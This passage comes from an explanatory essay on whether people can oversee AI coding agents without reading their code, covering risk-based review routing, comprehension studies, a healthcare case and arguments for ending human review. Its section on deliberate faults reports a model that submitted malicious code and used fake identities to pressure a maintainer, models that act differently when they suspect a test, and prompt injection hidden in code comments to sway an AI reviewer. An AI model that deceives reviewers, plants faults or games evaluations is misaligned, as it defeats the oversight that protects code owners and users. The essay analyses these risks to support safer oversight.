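The paper says that safety did not decline when Meta relaxed the threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. But it gives no separate incident or revert rates for before and after the threshold was relaxed, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

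The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. If human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, the true reduction was about 70%, and if they took 330% longer, it was about 77%. The other timing result, a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, is possible. Simple changes would probably have closed faster anyway, and neither figure accounts for that.

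### Other companies' routing rules

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a model to label each pull request high or low risk. Changes to payments, login, security, infrastructure and stored data are high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and switched-off features are low risk. Two fixed rules override the model. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and any change to certain protected folders needs a human reviewer.

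Vercel ran the risk labels silently for about three weeks, then showed them to engineers, and then let low-risk changes merge without review. It had decided in advance to stop if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review were reverted, compared with two of the 513 that people chose to review anyway. Engineers probably asked for review when they were less sure of a change, so the groups aren't equivalent. The difference could also be due to chance, since both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time if review had no effect.

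Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The warning label may have prompted some of those comments, but review by risk is supposed to focus reviewers' attention on such changes. Reviewers can still miss faults. The only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

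Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a simpler rule based on file locations. A person must review any change that touches something on a list that includes login tokens, database changes and outside software packages. An automated reviewer can approve everything else. Such a list is easy to inspect and hard for an agent to get around with a persuasive explanation. However, a new folder of payment code counts as low risk until someone adds it to the list.

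Either approach could let the gift card bug through. If the function that builds reference numbers sat in a folder of general utilities, a file list might not include it. Vercel's model should treat payment code as high risk, but it labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of danger in the diff. Three lines that add the time to a piece of text don't obviously concern payments. The shop should put the function on a protected list and have a reviewer that searches for the code that uses it.

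The customer-service software company Intercom does not let its agent approve large changes, which encourages engineers to submit small ones that are easier to check and undo. *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of Intercom's changes merge with no human reviewer, though the engineer who ships a change must still watch it in production and be ready to reverse it. The company says 0.53% of AI-written backend changes were reverted, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. This comparison has the same fault as Meta's, because over 93% of Intercom's pull requests involve agents, so the ones that people still write themselves are probably unusual, and many may be difficult.

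### What a risk score can miss

Meta first built its risk score to decide which changes to hold back from release. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) wanted to prevent a large share of severe faults by holding back a small share of changes. They would hold some changes only over weekends and restrict riskier ones more tightly. RADAR uses the same kind of score to decide which changes nobody needs to read, so the faults the score misses matter much more. In the example above, 40% of the changes that cause incidents fall outside the flagged group.

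*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports similar misses at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes have caused incidents. Its model found 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If those rates hold in ordinary use, then out of 10,000 changes the model would clear about 9,575, and 106 of those would cause incidents. The paper suggests using the model to relax release freezes, which block every change during important periods, "without compromising safety". This would be less safe than a complete freeze because of the 106 additional incidents, though the company might reasonably accept them in return for thousands of harmless releases.

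Rare failures may not show up in even a carefully kept record. Suppose a runbook causes an incident once in every 1,000 changes. There is a 61% chance that its first 500 changes cause no incidents. If the company then raises the limit to 2,000 changes a day, the runbook will cause about two incidents a day. Similarly, a fault that occurs once in 2,000 changes would probably not have appeared among Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes.

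Harm that builds up over many changes is even harder to catch, because these systems score one change at a time. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* covers only outages that the unnamed company could trace to a particular change. If 40 changes each add one database query to the shop's checkout page, each is low risk, but together they can make the page too slow. A score based on outages with one identifiable cause is built without any examples of this. It would also miss the gradual loss of structure that SlopCodeBench measured, which makes later work harder long before it causes an outage.

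Agents also change, so a runbook might build its 60-day record with one model and then run on another that makes different mistakes. The feedback can get worse too, because once people stop reading low-risk changes, the company learns about a fault only if it leads to a revert or an incident. Any other fault looks like a success, and the next version of the score may be trained to treat it as one.

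*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring the routing decisions. Benjamin Stark says that Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, treats replacing the reviewing model as a policy change that needs an executive's approval. Mirage requires human approval for any change to its list of risky files. Its staff also meet weekly to read every AI-approved change after it has merged. That would reveal faults that had gone unnoticed, although it reduces the wait for review more than the amount of reading.

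Sampling takes less effort but finds faults slowly. If 1% of automatically approved changes contain a serious fault, an engineer who reads three random changes a week, as Thoughtworks suggests, will take about 33 weeks on average to come to a faulty one. A team would do better to sample more heavily for a few weeks after it changes the model, the reviewing prompt or the threshold.

### Restoring human approval at Amazon

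Amazon is the best-known company reported to have brought back human approval, though it disputes much of the story. In December 2025, a disruption affected its cloud service for tracking costs in one region. The Financial Times linked the disruption to AI, but Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

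In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. An internal briefing note described a trend of incidents in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained documents in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

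Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Agents in Xu and Wu's experiment similarly followed outdated instruction files.

The only new approval Amazon confirms is therefore the peer review for production access, which applies whether or not AI is involved. It also covers actions that code review can't, because a person who misconfigures permissions or acts on bad advice can take down a service without submitting a diff. A company that applies risk-based review only to code changes leaves those actions unchecked.

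## What people understand about code they have not read

Review by risk depends on the person who reads the dangerous changes still understanding the surrounding system. Steering an agent through tests and rules also depends on that understanding, because someone has to know what could go wrong before asking for a check.

Reading less code could weaken a developer's knowledge of a particular system. A developer who knows that the shop's gift cards and refunds get their reference numbers from the same function will ask for a test that repeats both kinds of payment, while one who doesn't will probably test only refunds.

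People carry the general skill of finding faults from job to job. Someone who has dealt with lost replies before will suspect that any code that sends requests over a network might repeat payments, and can write a rule for code that doesn't exist yet.

Teams also need shared knowledge. If only the owner knows why large refunds wait a day, a developer could approve a rule that every refund goes out immediately, and no colleague would object.

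### Knowing your own program

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent or a chatbot, both running GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files, showed its edits as diffs to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code and offered only short, generic snippets, so students who used it wrote most of the program themselves.

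The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. The table gives the effect size as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Question | Agent users' score | Chatbot users' score | Effect size (d) |
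|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen to the site if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so the agent users barely recognised their own programs. This matters little for oversight, because both snippets did the same thing. The third result is more worrying, because a person who doesn't know what a function is for can't specify a good test of it. But agent users predicted changes in the site's behaviour as well as the others did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent can understand what a program does without understanding its code.

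The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group's early advantage largely vanished. In a model that adjusts for background skill, the group scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In that model, better starting code accounts for a gain of 18 points and weaker comprehension for a loss of 20 points. That split is less certain than the comprehension results, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistant but not the students' comprehension.

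The experiment compares delegating code with writing it, so it doesn't directly show what people lose when they stop reading diffs. The closest evidence is within the agent group, where the seven students who sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes let edits through without a decision. The first group also had stronger backgrounds, and even they understood less on average than the chatbot users. Reading diffs may help people understand code, but it doesn't seem to help as much as writing the code.

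Students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well, but most preferred the agent anyway. Among professionals in the LeadDev survey, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

### Learning to find faults

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All had more than a year's experience with Python, but none had used Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

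The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them how the library works.

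Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who delegated all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious or capable developers may have asked better questions.

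Weak debugging skills are a serious problem for a team that relies on tests. A developer who has never seen how Trio programs fail won't know which failures to test for and, when a test fails, may not be able to tell whether the test or the code is wrong. But the quiz only measured what people failed to learn about one unfamiliar library, so it can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

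Experiments on other tasks disagree about whether AI help improves people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who asked for finished work, though again participants had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

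Short experiments like these can show that people learn less from a task when they delegate it, but not how that adds up over years of employment. An engineer who has to fix the payment system at night has a stronger reason to learn it than a paid participant does, and has months to catch up. But an engineer who delegates every repair may keep missing the chance to learn debugging from errors. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to follow working developers for months or years, as Shen and Tamkin recommend.

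### What a team knows together

The evidence on shared knowledge is weaker still. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from what practitioners have written. It proposes that automating review reduces shared ownership, knowledge transfer and reviewers' skill, which makes the team worse at reviewing later changes. This is plausible, but it is based on opinions rather than measurements of the effect.

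In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of developers said that code authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting their work, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that trying out a design with AI is so quick that the discussion often waits until the pull request. If nobody reads the pull request either, colleagues may never hear about the design.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for signs of declining attention in more than 2,100 open-source repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests classed as non-AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people running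 many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also declined. These figures are consistent with teams knowing less about their code, but review and comment counts don't measure understanding.

### Reviewing with an automated review in hand

An automated reviewer could make up for some of this lost knowledge by pointing out faults people would otherwise miss. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. The developers worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but told the developers it was automated.

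| Help given | Planted problems reported (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added few of their own. Their comments clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned. If they had searched as well as people did unaided, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, together they would have found about 71%. They reported more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the reviews saved time, because the developers had to read and check GPT-4's comments.

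The experiment is small, and although it estimates that GPT-4's help had almost no effect, the uncertainty runs from roughly half the odds of finding a planted problem to twice the odds. GPT-4 is also far behind current AI reviewers. People reported more faults when the tool found more, as in the complete review, but that review included no false comments, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have rejected them. If people mostly repeat what the tool finds, the team's ability to catch faults depends largely on the tool.

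Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the code before seeing the automated review. They didn't test that order, and developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

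Workplace studies also provide little evidence that automated help saves reviewers time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no significant fall in human comments per pull request after a company introduced an automated reviewer. In a randomised trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt obliged to check the fixes too. Hiding the fixes from reviewers by default removed the delay.

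Telling people that AI wrote the code may not make them read it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex. But their eyes moved in similar-sized jumps across labelled and unlabelled code, which the researchers treat as a sign of equal thoroughness. The study didn't measure whether they found more faults in the labelled code.

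Newer experiments on reliance are scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still uses the 2024 experiment to warn against trusting automated reviews too much, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled studies of this reliance and of its effect on reviewers' skills.

### Explanations and demonstrations instead of diffs

One reply to these concerns is that reading diffs never guaranteed understanding. *Pull Requests Were Never Really About the Code* (2026), an essay by an engineer with more than ten years of reviewing experience, argues that talking to the author usually worked better. When a colleague changed over a hundred files to redesign an internal tool, the engineer asked the colleague to explain each major decision. Such conversations revealed the author's reasons and sometimes gaps in the author's own understanding. The essay proposes that authors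 record this explanation with each change.

One of the essay's sample questions, "What happens if this call fails?", would have exposed the shop's original refund bug. But the method only works if the author can answer. If an agent wrote the function and the developer only passed on its summary, the conversation may reveal that nobody understands the code. An explanation also leaves out whatever its author hasn't noticed, so a clear account of adding the time to every reference number might never have mentioned gift cards.

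In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should show people evidence suited to the task. This could be a visual preview of a web page, or a short account of the main steps in a data-processing program, including how it handles missing values. They point out that when the same agent writes both the code and the tests, people have to check the tests as well, because these may misrepresent what the user wanted too.

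Their paper defines verifiability as how often a person's verdict on an agent's work agrees with the correct verdict. To measure it, the shop could prepare changes with known faults, show some developers the diffs and others a demonstration, and compare their decisions. It would need to count missed faults separately from false alarms, because if only one change in 50 were faulty, a developer who approved everything would agree with the correct verdict 98% of the time.

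Wang and colleagues propose these displays but don't test them or settle how to evaluate them. Other studies offer only hints. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people who used an agent had summaries and a preview of the running site, but still understood their code less well than the students who wrote their own. No group used the agent without those aids, so we can't tell whether they helped. In Khojah and colleagues' study, the labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 practitioners used it as background or as a requirement to check the code against. None of these studies measured whether people find more faults with such a display than with a diff.

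*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes the operator of a healthcare practice's software, who had no formal training in software engineering. She used agents to build the software and had to manage without reading the code. She tried each change in a private copy before release, which worked well for pages and tasks she could see. The worst failures were in things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate.

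She didn't need to understand every line, but she needed to know what each check had measured and what its result could prove. She had faults recreated to see whether the tests would catch them. This is one person's experience with one system, and it doesn't show that her methods reduced defects. It is still useful as an example of how a demonstration can miss faults. A demonstration of the refund page, like the shop's end-to-end test, would miss the double payment unless someone knew to include a lost reply.

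## Whether steering through the loop is sufficient oversight

People oversee a coding agent if they can notice a serious fault in its work, understand it, stop or reverse it, and take responsibility for the result. Line-by-line review must meet the same four conditions to count as oversight.

| Can people... | Line-by-line review | Steering through checks, rules and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| notice a serious fault? | If the diff shows it and the reader has time to look properly | If a check, automated reviewer or monitor reveals it |
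| understand it? | If the reader knows the surrounding code | If someone still learns how the system works |
| stop or reverse it? | They can refuse the change before it merges | They can block the merge, release in stages and roll back |
| answer for it? | A named person approved the change | A named person must own the checks and the decision to merge unread code |

For the change that added the time to the shop's payment reference numbers, code review and testing both depend on somebody knowing that gift card payments use the same function. A reviewer has to remember this on the day of the review, while a test written a year ago still runs. But a reviewer who knows the system can also spot a danger that nobody has written a test for.

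Experienced developers disagree about how much code they need to read to oversee an agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) contrasts Ronacher, who uses Codex for reviews but also reviews code himself, with Steinberger, who reads little code but watches the agent, steps in when necessary and tests the program by hand. Willison (2026) argues that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". That may well be true of finding faults, but a team can validate a change thoroughly and still have nobody who could explain the code during an outage.

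### Monperrus's case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, claims to be the first to argue that coding agents should completely replace mandatory human review. The paper reports no new experiment and argues from earlier evidence:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce style, pass on knowledge and keep one another aware of changes.
2. Agents can serve all of these purposes at least as well as people, at lower cost and on every change.
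3. Human review of agent-written code gives false assurance. The code looks plausible and its tests pass, and careful reading takes so much effort that people approve it anyway.
4. People can't review as fast as agents write, so the queue grows and the reading gets worse.
5. As agents find more defects, fewer remain that only a person would find, but human review still takes 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organisations. For routine changes, its cost already exceeds its benefit.

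Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review agent-written code. Humans would step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. With these exceptions, the proposal resembles the risk-based review that Meta and Vercel already practise.

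Monperrus also keeps human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to, an exception that could cover a lot of ordinary work. The shop's rule that large refunds wait a day is such a requirement until somebody writes it down. Teams can't reliably identify these changes in advance, because if they knew which requirement was missing, they would usually have given it to the agent.

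The third and fourth steps fit much of the evidence on overloaded reviewers, but not the evidence from the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where reviewers sent more work back.

The second step is much weaker. Its main support is that agents went from solving under 2% of SWE-bench tasks to over 70% in roughly two years. In a SWE-bench task, somebody has already noticed and described a fault, and tests check whether the agent has fixed it. A reviewer has no such description and doesn't know whether there is a fault. An agent that is excellent at fixing a reported double payment might still fail to flag a change that adds the time to a reference number.

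Monperrus's evidence on automated review comes partly from a 2022 model whose comments matched those of trained reviewers on part of a test set. Current tools are better, but in CodeReviewBench's live data, even the tool with the highest recall found only about half of the problems that developers went on to fix. Anthropic's automated reviews take about 20 minutes, and CodeReviewBench's researchers kept finding new problems when they reviewed the same pull requests again, although Monperrus calls automated reviews instantaneous and deterministic. Monperrus's paper gives no separate argument that agents can keep a team aware of changes. It concedes that teams may lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for this.

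Even if human review is poor, automated review may not be good enough. Suppose the shop's code has 100 serious faults. Automated reviewers find 60 of them, and a tired person finds 20, including five that the automated reviewers missed. The person is the worse reviewer, but without that person's review, 40 faults get through instead of 35. Whether catching those five justifies having a person read the code depends on how much harm they would do, and the 35 that everyone misses are a problem either way.

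The fifth step depends on how many faults only a person would find, but Monperrus gives no estimate. Meta's experts apparently judged that human reviewers would have caught none of the incidents among the changes RADAR handled. But *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites research on three open-source projects, which found that components whose changes received little participation from reviewers had more defects after release. That research predates coding agents, and those components may have differed in other ways.

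### Replies to the main objections

Monperrus accepts that a model may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, and proposes requiring approval from all of several independent agents, perhaps using different models. Shared blind spots limit how much this helps. One false alarm can also block a good change, and if a person has to settle those disputes, some changes will again wait for human review.

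The paper also recommends training reviewer models to answer "I don't know" and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right. That would direct people to the changes a model marks as uncertain. It wouldn't help with a fault the model never considered, because that fault wouldn't lower the model's confidence.

Monperrus also acknowledges that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may miss the vulnerabilities that the writer tends to produce, and proposes using a leading model that specialises in security. Such a reviewer would probably find more vulnerabilities of familiar kinds, but its greater skill wouldn't make its mistakes independent of the writer's. Giving the reviewer different evidence addresses that problem more directly.

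Monperrus replies that teams should protect a system's architecture through design documents and dedicated reviews, because reviewers of individual changes rarely consider it. That is a fair description of ordinary review. But someone must still check whether thousands of separate changes follow the architecture, and automatic style checks would barely detect the loss of structure that SlopCodeBench measured.

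### A healthcare platform whose operator did not read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice where line-by-line review was never realistic. The untrained operator of the practice's software could not have built it alone. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and examined six months of project records. The software helped with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and ran access controls, backups and audits in the background.

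At the start of each session, the main coding agent reread the project's rules, its task lists and any relevant skill files. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. The finished change had to pass the project's tests. Then a second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. The operator tried the change in a private copy of the platform, and nothing went live without her explicit approval.

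She could also order wider audits by new agents that had not seen the development conversation. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their independent answers. Agents could propose lessons from a session, but only the ones she approved went into later sessions. The coding agents had no access to live data. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that her control was concentrated where an agent's output became permanent or could affect the business.

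The researchers compared her checks with four outside references that were not used to create them. Three were published lists of common security weaknesses, and the fourth was the US HIPAA Security Rule, which sets safeguards for electronic health information. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). That is a good result for someone without training, but it shows only that a check addressed each of those 69 items, not that the checks worked. The references are public, so the models may have learned them in training.

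Some of the checks failed. Some monitors tracked backup steps instead of confirming that the backups were usable, and an audit silently stopped. Another monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the practice's operations. Most of the other faulty checks gave false reassurance, but this one could do damage directly because it could act on its errors.

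Ferris and Bonilla identify four recurring concerns, which a team can put as questions about any check:

1. Does it observe the outcome people want, or something that usually goes with it? The shop should count refunds in the payment company's records, not refund requests that its own server sent.
2. Is there evidence that it ran? A nightly comparison of payments that crashed last Tuesday raises no alarms, and neither does one that found nothing wrong.
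3. Do missing or empty results stay visible? If 100 payment checks should run and only 80 report back, all of them passing, the dashboard should show 80 out of 100 and not a pass rate of 100%.
4. Is its authority limited enough that a wrong verdict can't cause immediate harm? A monitor that suspects a refund has failed should alert a person. If it sends the refund again, it may recreate the double payment.

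The four questions apply only to checks that somebody has thought to write, so the shop's tests could satisfy all of them and still miss the gift card bug.

The operator did well on the tests of whether she could stop changes and answer for them, because she controlled every release. She could notice faults in pages and tasks she could try herself, but had to rely on other software to find the rest. The case doesn't show what she could have done about a serious fault that the agents couldn't explain.

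The study also covers one case, with no comparison group. The operator helped create both the platform and the way of supervising it, so her account may be too favourable, although the researchers checked it against records where they could. The agents that built and reviewed the software used models from the same family. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her workflow made the platform secure, and they didn't assess whether the platform complied with health-privacy law.

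### Why an agent is not a compiler

Programmers have stopped reading a machine's output before. Few now inspect the instructions a compiler produces from their programs. Ferris and Bonilla trace how other ways of checking compilers developed after FORTRAN replaced much hand-written machine code in the 1950s. Researchers proved a compiler for arithmetic expressions correct in 1967, and a US standards body published test programs for FORTRAN in 1973. Researchers later checked each translation separately, proved a realistic compiler correct, and ran random programs through several compilers to compare the results.

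No realistic compiler was proved correct until 2009, more than fifty years after FORTRAN. By then, programmers had relied on compilers for decades, based on testing and experience. Compilers are therefore a precedent for replacing inspection of a machine's output with evidence short of a complete proof.

Ferris and Bonilla consider the analogy with compilers limited, because agents infer what an incomplete request means, work in environments that change, and may alter their own tests. The first difference matters most. A FORTRAN program has a fairly precise meaning, so researchers can ask whether the machine instructions preserve it. The request "Refund customers who return goods" doesn't specify what should happen when a reply gets lost or when a customer paid partly with points. Also, a programmer who trusts a compiler has still written or read the source program, while a developer who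 merges an agent's work unread may have seen only the request.

The comparison works better when an agent translates an existing program into another language. The old program defines most of the right answers, so a team can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. That may be one reason Ronacher has had success using loops for translation but little success using them for new code meant to last.

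### Faults that an agent introduces on purpose

So far the faults have mostly been mistakes or shortcuts to pass a test. Trębacz and colleagues warn that AI-written code may introduce severe bugs and vulnerabilities "accidentally or intentionally", and say that developers can't assume the systems writing it are trustworthy. An intentional fault is one the agent introduces to bring about a result people would forbid, such as a hidden way into the shop's payment system.

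Checks that work well against mistakes can fail against deliberate faults. In an earlier example, a tenth of the wrong changes passed the shop's tests. That rate applies only if the agent isn't choosing its errors with the tests in mind. An agent that has read the tests can choose a fault they don't cover, and nearly every such change will pass. Seeding random faults to measure the tests won't reveal this weakness, and hiding tests from the agent helps more.

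Random sampling offers little protection against rare faults. If one change in 1,000 contains a deliberate fault, an engineer who reads three random changes a week will take more than six years on average to read one, and may not recognise it. A deliberate fault would have been easy to hide in a change like the one to the reference numbers, which was short, had a sensible purpose and caused damage in another part of the program.

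In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the maintainer refused, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. This is a clear example of human review stopping a deliberate fault, but we can't tell from one incident how often review would do so.

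Getting hostile code past both a person and a model is harder than getting it past either one, because the two reviewers have different weaknesses. An attacker can pressure or deceive a person, as the fake identities were meant to do. Monperrus accepts that an attacker could also hide instructions in a code comment to make a reviewing model approve the change, and says that no defence fully solves this.

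An agent's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, and that models now often suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how this changed the model's behaviour.

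Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model would deliberately add faults to code when it expects not to be caught. If a trial would expose such a model 90% of the time, a trial that finds no deliberate faults lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If such a model would recognise half of the trials as tests and behave well in them, the same result lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. If it would recognise all of them, the chance stays at 1%.

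This affects evidence about the agent more than evidence about its code. A unit test that counts payments gives the same result whatever the model suspected while writing the function, unless the code itself can detect the test, as some agents' code did in ImpossibleBench. But a clean record on supervised work may not predict what the agent will do unsupervised. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

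Limits on what an agent can do matter more for deliberate faults than for mistakes, because detection is uncertain. AISI concluded from its incident that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. The shop could prevent the agent that writes payment code from editing the acceptance tests, approving its own changes or reaching live payment systems. Trębacz and colleagues treat automated code review as one layer of defence, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews among the measures that block harmful behaviour, along with sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems.

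### Who answers for the code

Some legal duties require human oversight without requiring anyone to read code. Farrag and Saber summarise two in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk systems, so a company doesn't take on these duties just by using one to write code for its online shop.

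Some companies apply stricter procedures to regulated code. Meta, for example, sends changes covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to human reviewers. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes three levels of human oversight according to how much a change matters to regulators, and maps them to the Bank of Thailand's policy on AI risk and several other frameworks. It estimates that companies would keep 84% to 97% of the speed they gain from coding agents, but that range comes from a calculation, not a trial.

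Many organisations also separate duties, so that nobody can both make a sensitive change and approve it. If one developer directs the agent that writes a change and controls the instructions of the agent that approves it, that developer may control both steps even though the record shows two accounts. To keep the duties separate, a company would need someone else to control the reviewing agent, its instructions and the approval threshold.

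The vendors' contracts mostly leave responsibility with the customer. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with 18 policy documents from seven companies. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says in its terms that users are "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" its suggestions. It also offers a product that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk threshold the customer sets. Farrag and Saber note that the terms and the product are consistent, because the customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible. The problem is that the approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the judgement.

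GitHub's agent can't approve or merge a pull request, so a person must do both. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no equivalent duty in the three documents for enterprise customers that they searched, though other laws or contracts may impose one.

Even when a person approves a change, the record doesn't show what they understood. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation they collected that records whether users carried out the checks their terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change or asked for corrections.

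Naming a responsible person can't make up for failing the other tests. Farrag and Saber use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for a failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. This could happen to a developer who approves hundreds of changes a week, or to someone who owns a set of checks but has no time to investigate when they fail.

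Answerability would mean more than blame only if the shop recorded which checks ran on a change, what evidence the approver looked at and which risks they accepted. After the gift card payments went wrong, an ordinary approval would show which developer let the change through, but not whether they knew that gift cards used the same function.
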